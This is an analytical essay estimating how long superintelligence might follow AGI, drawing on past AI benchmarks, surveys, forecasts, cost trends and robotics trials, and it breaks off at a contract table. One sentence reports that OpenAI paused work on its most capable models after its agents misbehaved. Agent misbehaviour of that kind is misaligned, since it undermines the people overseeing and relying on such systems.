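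This record fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view that the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on the scale of intelligence. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it. Slate Star Codex finds the data "overall very convincing" and considers how to reconcile them with Yudkowsky's argument, which it also finds strong. One possible explanation, which the blog credits to Grace, is mutational load, the harmful mutations that everyone carries in differing numbers. These may make two brains with the same plan perform very differently, just as a cracked cylinder can make one car perform much worse than another of the same model.

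### Converting old years into new ones

The slow cases happened when computing power grew slowly. According to Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Over the 49 years of the chess case, that compounds to a factor of about 400 million. Effective compute in AI now grows about tenfold a year, a rate that produces the same increase in under nine years. By the same calculation, the three or four decades of draughts become six or seven years, and the three decades of Go become a little over five.

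This calculation counts only cheaper hardware. Chess programmers also found better methods, and some had bigger budgets and special chips. If better methods had contributed as much as better hardware, the chess case would convert to about 17 years at today's pace instead of nine. The conversion also assumes that progress depends on computing power and that tenfold growth continues. Still, it makes the past cases look much closer to recent forecasts. Image recognition also fits the pattern, since its three-year interval came after researchers had begun to train on much more powerful hardware.

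### Cases from the past two years

Newer tests suggest the same, although most of them don't measure the top of the human range well. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. The average person in the foundation's trials solved about 60 percent of the puzzles, while the leading models at the time solved less than 10 percent. In 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that the best score before 2027 would be 96.5 percent. Models would then have gone from far below the average person to far above in less than two years.

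ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In July Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. The same day it scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The difference comes from the software around the model, so only the lower score is comparable with the earlier ones. Whether Astra had matched people by September depends on which harness one thinks is fair.

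A test that people can complete perfectly also can't show how far a machine has surpassed them. Contests against experts are more informative. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This shows that AI had surpassed these experts by then, but not how long it took to get there from the level of an ordinary person, because there is no date for when it first reached that level.

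The evidence is less clear for forecasting. People who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A founder told its author that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent. The author believes them but says the stock-market result could be luck. Trading profits can also come from spotting bad prices quickly, which is a different skill from predicting what will happen next year.

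AI was late to manage some tasks that people find easy. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude did not finish Pokémon Red, a video game that many children complete, until May 2026, and it needed about 112,000 steps.

### How far single tasks can be trusted

The table leaves out crossings that are still under way, which makes crossings look shorter than they typically are. For example, language models have for some time written stories as well as an ordinary person can, but few critics would rank them with the best novelists, so the length of that crossing is still unknown. Other skills are missing because nobody measured when machines matched an ordinary person. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to extend the AI Impacts data, found tasks on which researchers had compared machines only with experts.

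The interval is hard to measure for diabetic retinopathy, damage from high blood sugar that doctors look for in photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, estimates that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the systems she names date from 1996 and 2016, twenty years apart. Ordinary people can't do the task, so there is no lower mark to measure from. The upper mark is also doubtful, because a system that matches specialists in one study can still perform poorly in a clinic. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images from American veterans. The algorithms caught between 51 and 86 percent of diseased eyes, and most did no better than human graders.

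Nearly all these tasks are also easy to score, and skills that are hard to score will probably take longer. Those skills may also matter most, because the interval depends on the last skills to reach the human level. Suppose ten skills are the last to reach the human level, all at about the same time, and each has a three-in-four chance of becoming superhuman within three years. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten do so is only about 6 percent.

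But few people worked on draughts, and no draughts program helped to write its successor. An AGI would have enormous budgets behind it and could do research itself. The record therefore can't rule out a short interval, but it does make it hard to argue that machines pass through the human range quickly simply because the range is narrow.

### What researchers expected

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom polled AI researchers about this interval. They approached 549 people in four groups, including the hundred most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty. The median estimates were 10 percent for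 two years and 75 percent for thirty. Among the most cited authors, they were 5 percent and 50 percent.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016 and 2022. The first survey had 352 respondents, and both counted anyone who had published at a leading AI conference as an expert, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The interval ran from when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers to when they were vastly better than humans at all professions. The median estimate of the chance that machines would make this transition within two years was 10 percent in both surveys. The median estimate for within thirty years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in 2022.

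Fitting a log-normal curve (a bell curve with time on a logarithmic scale) to each pair of answers gives a rough estimate of the time within which respondents thought superintelligence had an even chance of following AGI. It is about 12 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 30 in the 2016 survey and 19 in the 2022 survey. All three surveys predate the public release of ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

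The answers may not be very firm either. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automating all labour also requires companies to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a very long time for that to take. Rewording the same question moved answers by 10 to 15 years. A survey that sensitive to wording can't really distinguish an interval of two years from one of ten.

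### What the crowd expects

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter interval. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), a Metaculus question by the user casens, sets a low threshold for the start of the interval. A "weakly general" AI must seem human in conversation to pass a form of the Turing test, pass a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The interval ends with a superintelligence that can match the best humans at anything people could do in 2021, including sport and cooking, though it may build specialised machines to do so.

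In 2026, the median forecast from 357 forecasters on Metaculus was an interval of 28.1 months. The combined forecast gave a 25 percent chance of an interval under 8.5 months and a 25 percent chance of one over 117 months, almost ten years. The median was 42.2 months in November 2024 and has stayed around 30 since 2025. Interpolating between the published points gives roughly a 30 percent chance of an interval shorter than a year.

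Forecasters on Metaculus think AGI and superintelligence are very unlikely to arrive on the same day. In 2025 they gave a 1.2 percent chance to an interval of less than about a day and a 12.1 percent chance to one of more than fifty years. An older question asks how long after AGI a "superintelligent oracle" will arrive, which must answer questions but doesn't have to do physical tasks such as cooking or playing football. The median forecast was 19.1 months in early 2025 and 22.4 months that October. Leaving out the physical tasks shortens the forecast interval by less than one might expect.

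Differences in definition don't easily explain why the Metaculus crowd and the researchers disagree. Metaculus measures from a far weaker machine than AI Impacts does, which should make the interval longer. But its superintelligence is also weaker, since it only has to equal the best humans, and that should make the interval shorter. The two groups also disagree mainly about the near future. The crowd puts the chance that superintelligence follows within thirty years between 75 and 88 percent, not far above the surveys. It puts the chance within two years at almost 50 percent, compared with the researchers' 10 percent.

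The crowd's forecasts don't fit together perfectly. Its median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, and adding its 28-month estimate for the gap to superintelligence gives January 2030. But its median for the "first general AI system", which also has to show skill in robotics, is November 2030. Together, these dates put superintelligence ten months before general AI, even though a machine that equals the best humans at everything should easily pass the general-AI test. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because medians of lopsided distributions don't generally add up and different people answered each question, but it is a reason to doubt that the 28-month figure is accurate to the nearest year.

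### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on detailed models instead of collected opinions. In its scenario *AI 2027*, a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of one another in 2027, because automated research speeds up AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that the real world has moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At that rate, nine months of the scenario would take 10 to 13 months. This only weakly supports a short interval, because the comparison covers the years before AI does most of the research, and the scenario's fastest progress comes afterwards.

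The project's current model starts from an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, guesses that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their normal speed. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

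After the automated coder, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has two more milestones. One is Greenblatt's TED-AI, which matches the best professionals and which the forecasters also call AGI. The other is superintelligence, which the paper defines as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. If AGI were measured by the median person, the interval would begin before TED-AI, and possibly before the automated coder.

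The 2026 update makes very short intervals less likely, because it accounts for a company having to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method. The forecasters then adjust the results by hand, in both directions. Eli Lifland shortens the interval, mainly because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Brendan Halstead gives each simulated run a maximum time from the coder to TED-AI, picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. As a result, at least a quarter of his runs reach TED-AI within two years of the coder, and at least half within five. In a quarter of runs he also sets a minimum of six months, for delays that the model may have missed.

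These adjustments are sensible, but they show how much the answer depends on judgment. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* notes that the retraining step was missing until recently and that there may be other such omissions.

### How the answer moves with the definitions

| Forecast | Where the interval starts | Where it ends | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | As good as a typical human at most professions | Greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
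| AI Impacts, 2022 | Better and cheaper than workers at every task | Vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Four tests of weak generality | Equals the best humans at every task, physical ones included | Median 28 months; middle half 8 to 117 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The same four tests | An oracle that answers questions | Median 22 months; middle half 5 to 159 |
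| Metaculus, 2026, from two median dates | The same four tests | General AI, with robotics | 38 months |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Months |
| Halstead, 2026 | Automated coder | Equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | At least a quarter of runs within 2 years, half within 5 |

Genewein and colleagues' interval runs from the level of the median person to a machine that outdoes whole research fields. None of these forecasts covers exactly that interval, which would be longer than one that stops at the level of the best individual.

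### The condition of full speed

The AI Futures Project's forecasts since its 2026 update assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down. The Metaculus questions don't assume this, so forecasters' answers should already allow for pauses, laws and accidents. That would make their interval longer than the project's even if everyone agreed about the technology.

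Companies did slow down in 2026. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training and other work on its most capable models after its agents misbehaved. Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the release of its next model.

Pauses like these don't necessarily lengthen the interval. A pause before AGI delays both AGI and superintelligence, and progress afterwards could be faster if chips pile up or researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. Only a pause between the two directly lengthens the interval, and a two-week pause would add less than 2 percent to an interval of 28 months. Shelving a release can also make the interval look shorter, because Metaculus counts weak AGI from its public announcement. If a company kept its first AGI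 private for a year, the public interval could be a year shorter than the real one. Longer pauses would matter far more, and the events of 2026 at least show that a leading company will sometimes stop when its own systems alarm it.

### Probably a few years, possibly months

At today's rate of growth in effective compute, the past cases correspond to an interval of between three and 17 years. The middle half of the crowd's forecast runs from eight months to almost ten years, and the old surveys imply one to three decades. Much of this evidence fits an interval of a few years. It fits a same-day arrival very badly, since no skill in the record went from ordinary to best in a single step and the crowd gives same-day arrival about a 1% chance.

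An interval of less than a year remains quite possible, mainly because AI may do most AI research by then, which was not true in any of the past cases. The skills that are hardest to score are a reason to expect a longer interval, because the past cases include almost none of them and they may well be the last to arrive.

The length of the interval depends about as much on the definitions as on the speed of the technology. If AGI means a machine equal to the top experts and superintelligence means one clearly better, a year or less seems believable. If AGI means a machine equal to the median person and superintelligence means one that outdoes whole research fields, several years looks more likely, even with fast progress. Nobody has been able to test any of these forecasts, and Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, the error margins widen so quickly that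 a median may be of little use for decisions. A government that planned on the crowd's forecast of 28 months would, by the same forecast, have about a 30 percent chance of getting less than one year.

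## What human-level machines are worth in themselves, above all as robots

Human-level machines that are reliable and cheap would be worth having even if superintelligence arrived two or three years after AGI, because most jobs don't need the most capable machine in existence. Once a machine can file an office's expense claims correctly every time, a far more intelligent one can't do that job any better.

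### What an ordinary task is worth

A small calculation shows how much reliability matters. The median *OSWorld 2.0* task, at 1.6 hours of a skilled person's time, costs $64 at an invented wage of $40 an hour. Suppose a firm lets a machine try first and pays a clerk $10 to check the result. If the machine failed, the firm pays the clerk another $64 to do the task properly. With a machine that costs c per attempt and succeeds with probability p,

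cost per task = c + 10 + 64 × (1 − p)

At Claude Opus 4.7's success rate of 13.9 percent, the total is $65 even if the machine costs nothing, so the firm is better off without it. At 95 percent, the total is about $13 plus c, and most of the $13 is the cost of checking. The firm saves that money only if it trusts the machine enough to stop checking. Beyond that point, more intelligence adds nothing to the value of the task, and only a lower c reduces the total.

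### A billion dollars of computing for a thousand

Genewein and colleagues estimate that c will fall fourfold each year. At that rate, AI work that needs $1 billion of computing today would need just under $1,000 worth in ten years, because 4^10 is a little over a million. They call the likely result "Cognitive Industrialization". Many suppliers would sell the same mental work at a low price, and customers could switch between them as easily as they now switch between makers of screws. This could happen even if AI never learned to do anything new.

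Spending on the most advanced AI, by contrast, has risen, with investment in AI hardware growing about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. The table starts both trends at an arbitrary $1 billion.

| Years from now | Cost of a fixed workload, falling fourfold a year | Frontier spending, growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $16 million | $16 billion |
| 6 | $244,000 | $244 billion |
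| 8 | $15,000 | $1.5 trillion |
| 10 | $954 | $9.5 trillion |

The growth in the last column can't continue for long, since $9.5 trillion is nearly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The middle column doesn't depend on investment growing. Cheaper chips and better methods would keep lowering the cost of a fixed ability without it, though both might improve more slowly.

Prices have recently fallen more than fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that the average drop is thirteenfold. Some of that comes from price competition, which can't keep prices falling below cost forever. The same benchmark score also may not reflect quite the same ability, because developers can tune a small model to a well-known test.

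They caution that much useful work may need larger models that cost more to run, and that companies may use their extra computing power for research or simulations instead of for customers. If people still have to do some of the tasks in a job, those tasks will also limit how much the firm saves. But the broad conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. If costs only halved each year, the billion-dollar workload would still cost about a million dollars after ten years.

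The same calculation applies to the first AGI. Suppose it costs $1,000 an hour to run, more than almost any employer would pay for a median person's work. If the cost falls fourfold a year, it reaches about $39 an hour after 28 months, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for the interval between AGI and superintelligence. So AGI might become cheaper than an office worker only around the time the first superintelligence appears. Most people would then meet human-level machines at work after superintelligence existed, and a short interval wouldn't make those machines any less important to them.

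### Where only the best will do

In a contest, adequate work can be worth little. If a defender's model finds 95 of the 100 security holes in a program and an attacker's better model finds all 100, the attacker has five ways in and needs only one. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for cases like this. They expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, so neither side would necessarily spend less.

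Research is partly a contest too, because the second team to prove a theorem gets little for it. Even a business that looks routine may have to compete. A shop's accounts only have to be right, but its prices and advertisements have to beat its competitors'. If machines take over the routine work, firms may compete mostly through the rest, where a better model is worth paying more for.

This is a serious objection to the idea that AGI will keep its value, and it probably holds for much of the work that governments worry about most. It is weaker for the large amount of work in which nobody is trying to beat the worker. Washing a patient or fixing a leaking pipe doesn't get harder when a rival buys a better model. Superintelligence might also make human-level machines cheaper by designing smaller models that do ordinary jobs just as well.

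A lot of the work without opponents is physical.

### Why laundry is harder than algebra

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what people now call Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for humans are hard for machines, and often the reverse. Computers did complicated mathematics for decades while most robots could not fold laundry or turn a doorknob. The usual explanation is that animals evolved to see, balance and grasp over hundreds of millions of years, so our brains do these things without our noticing the effort, whereas people have done algebra for only a few thousand years and still find it hard.

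The paradox also changed the meaning of "AGI". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. An older standard, the coffee test often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

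The human level is less arbitrary for robots than for mathematics. People built doors, stairs, kitchens and tools to suit human bodies, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out, so a robot with human reach and hands could use them without changes to the house. Going far beyond that level brings less, because tasks like opening a door don't require superhuman skill, although extra strength and endurance would be useful.

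A factory owner, though, can often rebuild the workplace to suit a simpler machine. About five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Hardly any have anything like a human hand. The case for human-like robots is strongest in homes, old kitchens and building sites, where the surroundings vary and the owner can't or won't change them.

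### From a camera image to a movement

Most robots that now attempt such work run on vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes one in detail. The San Francisco company makes models for many kinds of robot.

The robot has up to four cameras, one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. The model gets the current image from each camera, up to five earlier ones taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints. It also gets a text prompt with the task ("peel vegetables"), the next step ("pick up the peeler"), and labels for the desired speed and quality. The next step can be written by a second model of the same design, trained as a planner, or by a person. Another model can draw how the scene should look once the step is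 done, updating the picture at least every four seconds.

A network with about four billion parameters, which Google had already trained on images and text, turns all this into numbers that represent the scene and the instruction. A smaller network then starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a sequence of 50 commands for the joints or grippers, enough for one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new sequence based on newer images. Each prediction takes time, so during training the developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds to teach the model to keep its movements smooth.

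The model learns mainly by imitation. People steer robots through a task by remote control while the computer records what the cameras saw and how the robot moved. Training then adjusts the model π to make the following as large as possible:

average of log π(recorded movements | recent images and joint positions, prompt)

The model gets a better score when it gives a higher probability to what the robot did in that situation. But the recordings include clumsy attempts, and a model that copied all of them equally would be clumsy on average. To avoid this, people label each recording for quality and mistakes. The model learns how good and bad attempts differ, and the user then asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. This let the company train on failures and on attempts by its older models, which improved the results on every task where the researchers tested it.

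Other designs divide the work differently. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a slow network that interprets the scene and a fast one that corrects the movement 200 times a second. Figure's later model, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, also uses touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms.

### Thirty strange houses

In September, Figure ran the most informative home test of 2026. It rented 30 homes near San Francisco and had robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in them. The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and none of its training data came from these homes. Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere, but with different toys, towels and bedding.

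Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure used to test its robot, which were strict for a company testing its own product. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel, with the corners within about an inch of each other. Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, used one unchanged version of the model for each chore in all 30 homes, and gave no credit for partial success. An attempt also failed if a person stepped in for safety.

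Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent. A model with the same design and practice data, but without prior training on Figure's huge collection of human videos, succeeded in about 9 percent. The earlier Helix 02 needed data from the place where it would work. With half as much practice data, the new model succeeded as often in the 30 unfamiliar homes as its predecessor had at a single site, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

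That is a large improvement in what robots can do in places they have never seen, but nobody outside the company has checked the figures. A success rate of 56 percent is also far from useful in a home. If this overall rate also applied to tidying a room with 14 toys, the robot would put away each toy successfully about 96 percent of the time, since 0.96^14 is about 0.56. To tidy the whole room 99 percent of the time, it would have to fail with no more than about one toy in 1,400, instead of one in 25.

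The robots are also slow. In Figure's video, one took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person could do it in one or two minutes without hurrying. Slowness matters less than failure, because a robot can work while its owner is out.

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model for breadth more than endurance. Ai and colleagues gave it sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. It also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included*. That matched the success rate of human operators who had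 an average of 375 hours' experience with other robots but were steering those arms through the job for the first time.

The model needed help with new appliances. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model did part of the job, after a few false starts, when told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. In an early air-fryer experiment, half an hour spent rewording the explanation raised the success rate from 5 to 95 percent, one of the researchers says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. So some failures come from the instructions and not from the robot's control of its arms, but an ordinary person could load the potato without instructions that took half an hour to word.

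Comparisons between models suggest that the leading systems are still unreliable after practice. *LM-X* (2026) reports results for seven tasks on four types of real robot, with 20 attempts per task and the same practice data for each model. The paper's own model averaged 73.5 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and 36.4 percent for π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence.

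### Robots with jobs

Robots usually do paid work in easier settings. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's robots picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. They handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours during the ten-month pilot, according to BMW totals reported by Market Business News. That is about one part every 50 seconds, over fewer hours than one full-time employee works in ten months. BMW also installed extra barriers and partitions to keep people safe.

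RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot at a commercial laundry, running an earlier Physical Intelligence model, worked without human help 92 percent of the time, and that another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. The other 8 percent is nearly five minutes an hour, so one person could in theory cover about twelve such robots remotely if no two needed help at once. A customer's account published by Physical Intelligence mentions a team that steps in remotely. The longest unaided run in these reports is the 200 hours that Infobae credits to Helix 02 in a logistics job, which shows impressive endurance but tests a narrow set of movements.

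Staged videos deserve less weight. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots open doors, hang up clothes and make a bed in under two minutes, but the company doesn't say how many attempts it took.

Customers can nevertheless begin to buy robots. The company 1X advertises its home robot NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, with a person supervising remotely when it can't manage a task. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, October 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that offers house cleaning by humanoid robots. Chinese firms made 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix*. Shipments are a poor measure of useful work, however, because a laboratory or an exhibition hall can buy a robot without putting it to work.

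### Brooks and the anaesthetised fingers

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the whole approach is wrong for robot hands. He co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his later company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of humanoid robots to factories. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual jobs as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

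Brooks's main argument is that machines learned speech, images and language after engineers had put each kind of data into a form that preserved what matters to people. He rejects the common claim that they learned from raw data with no human guidance. Speech systems, for example, use methods that telephone engineers developed to keep a voice intelligible on a crowded line. Touch has no equivalent, because nobody has learned to record it, transmit it and play it back. The companies therefore train robots largely on video, which leaves out most of what a hand senses.

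The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

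Brooks also thinks the robots learn the wrong thing. Most systems learn which movement to make from the sensor readings at each instant. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

Some results since then count against Brooks. He cited a list of fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out, as things any eight-year-old can do and humanoids can't. Three months later, in a post about the "Robot Olympics", Holson's name for his challenges, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult tasks. It had to train its model for those tasks, but π0.7 later made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a shirt inside out with no special training. It used simple two-fingered grippers, and the paper describes no touch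 sensors. A planner that chooses each step also goes some way towards the plans Brooks wanted.

Video therefore took robots further than Brooks expected, at least in tasks where a wrist camera can show whether the grip is good. This doesn't prove that video will be enough for threading a needle or finding a coin in a pocket. Hardware may not be holding robots back. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity, and Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026) describes a new robot from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng with more than 1,500 touch points. But a capable hand still needs a model that can control it, and Brooks's complaint about missing touch data still applies to that model.

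The match experiment can also be read less gloomily, since the woman with numb fingers did light the match. A machine that took four times as long as a person but cost a tenth as much per hour would still be cheaper, provided it didn't break things. Brooks is probably right that robots are far from matching human hands in general, but a business can profit from robots that are much less dexterous than people.

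### Data, chips, falls and prices

The shortage of data may ease sooner than Brooks suggests. No existing collection of recorded movements compares to the text on the internet, so companies are making their own. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from real robots and reached 57.4 percent on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Figure collects videos of people's everyday activity. According to Леви, more than 86,000 people a week contribute, adding about 35 minutes of footage every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. A robot learns less from an hour of a person washing up than from an hour of a robot doing it, but Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent shows that the videos help.

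The variety of a robot's training data matters as well as the amount. When Physical Intelligence trained a version of π0.5 without the recordings from robots in many other homes, the share of familiar instructions it followed fell from 86 to 66 percent.

A robot also has to react within a fraction of a second, so it can't wait for a giant model in a distant data centre. The model in *TurboVLA* (2026) makes 32 predictions a second on one gaming graphics card and needs less than a gigabyte of the card's memory. It succeeded in 97.6 percent of 2,000 simulated trials, though most of them were simpler than tidying a stranger's house. Power is a tighter limit than memory. A card of that type can draw about 450 watts, so running it at full power would drain a battery of two kilowatt-hours (an assumed size) in under four and a half hours, even if the robot never moved.

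Two-legged robots can also fall on people. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot (Edwards, 2025, *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*). A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor releases about 600 joules when it topples, as much as a bowling ball dropped from a third-floor window. Wheels largely solve this problem but can't climb stairs.

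The price of a robot's body falls more slowly than the price of its computing. In remarks that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brooks guesses that robots may be four times as large as they need to be for the loads they lift, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. At Genewein and colleagues' rate, the computing cost of a fixed workload falls that much in a year. Recent robot prices have fallen faster than Brooks's guess would suggest. A humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s has an equivalent today at about $50,000, and the average price of the Chinese firm Unitree's humanoids fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times. But an average can fall because a company starts to sell smaller models, and metal, motors and batteries set a minimum price that software doesn't have.

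### What a superintelligence could hurry

A superintelligence might remove all of these limits within a month. It could design better hands, invent a way to record touch, and write control software that no human team would have thought of. General-purpose models already show a hint of this. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI didn't design to control machines, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connects it to a robotic arm.

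Simulation would help a great deal. Figure used only simulation to train the controller that keeps Helix 02 balanced, with more than 200,000 virtual robots practising at once. Even if each ran no faster than a real robot, they would accumulate about 23 years of practice in an hour. Simulation suits walking because programmers can model rigid limbs and hard floors fairly well. Wet cloth, sticky food and the give of a fingertip are much harder to simulate, and even a superintelligence would have to measure them in the real world before it could model them accurately.

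Testing takes longer still. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours. If the robots run for n hours in total without a serious injury, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. The maker therefore needs about three million hours without a serious injury. Ten robots running day and night would need 34 years, and a thousand would need four months. A clever designer can make the robot safer and choose more revealing tests, but someone still has to build the thousand robots, and each important design change may mean testing again.

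A robot's wear shows up only with use, and Hindustan Times says that making a robot that does a task once is much easier than making one that does it hundreds of times a day for years. Xpeng's co-president expects to consider home use only one or two years after its robot succeeds in shops and other businesses, partly because homes contain children, old people and pets.

Then factories have to make the robots in large numbers. If makers produced 100,000 useful humanoids in the first year and doubled output every year, they would need ten years to reach 100 million a year. If robots helped to build the factories and output doubled every three months, reaching that number would take two and a half years. Alex Gajewski, a founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. Even if he is right, somebody still has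 to mine the metals and make the motors, chips and batteries before the robot can assemble them.

A superintelligence could work around a shortage of good robots by directing human workers through earpieces or designing simple machines that each did one job. These methods would get a lot of physical work done without robots with human-level hands, but they wouldn't give a frail person at home a machine that could cook, clean and help them out of bed.

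So superintelligence would probably speed up robotics, perhaps from decades to years, but it would have trouble cutting years to weeks. Genewein and colleagues note that the ways AI can act on the world will matter greatly, but they leave predictions about general robotics out of their scope. Their routes to superintelligence depend almost entirely on software.

By late 2026 AI had written mathematical proofs beyond the ability of nearly every living person, while robots failed 44 percent of the time in the best published test in unfamiliar homes. These results fit the earlier simplified model, in which dexterity came last. If the share of toys a robot fails to put away halved every year, it would take almost six years to fall from one in 25 to one in 1,400, and that would cover only tidying. If software kept its present pace and became superintelligent in three years, it would outperform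 whole research fields before any robot could be trusted to tidy a child's bedroom.

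## What the two words do in contracts, laws and company commitments

People can argue for years about whether a machine counts as AGI, but when a contract or law uses the word, someone has to decide, because money or permission depends on the answer. The drafters have usually also assumed something about the interval between AGI and superintelligence. We can find out what they assumed by imagining that one system crosses both thresholds on the same day.

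### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received a licence to its technology. The licence didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The two companies have since changed the terms several times.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What Microsoft loses when it does |
|---|---|---|
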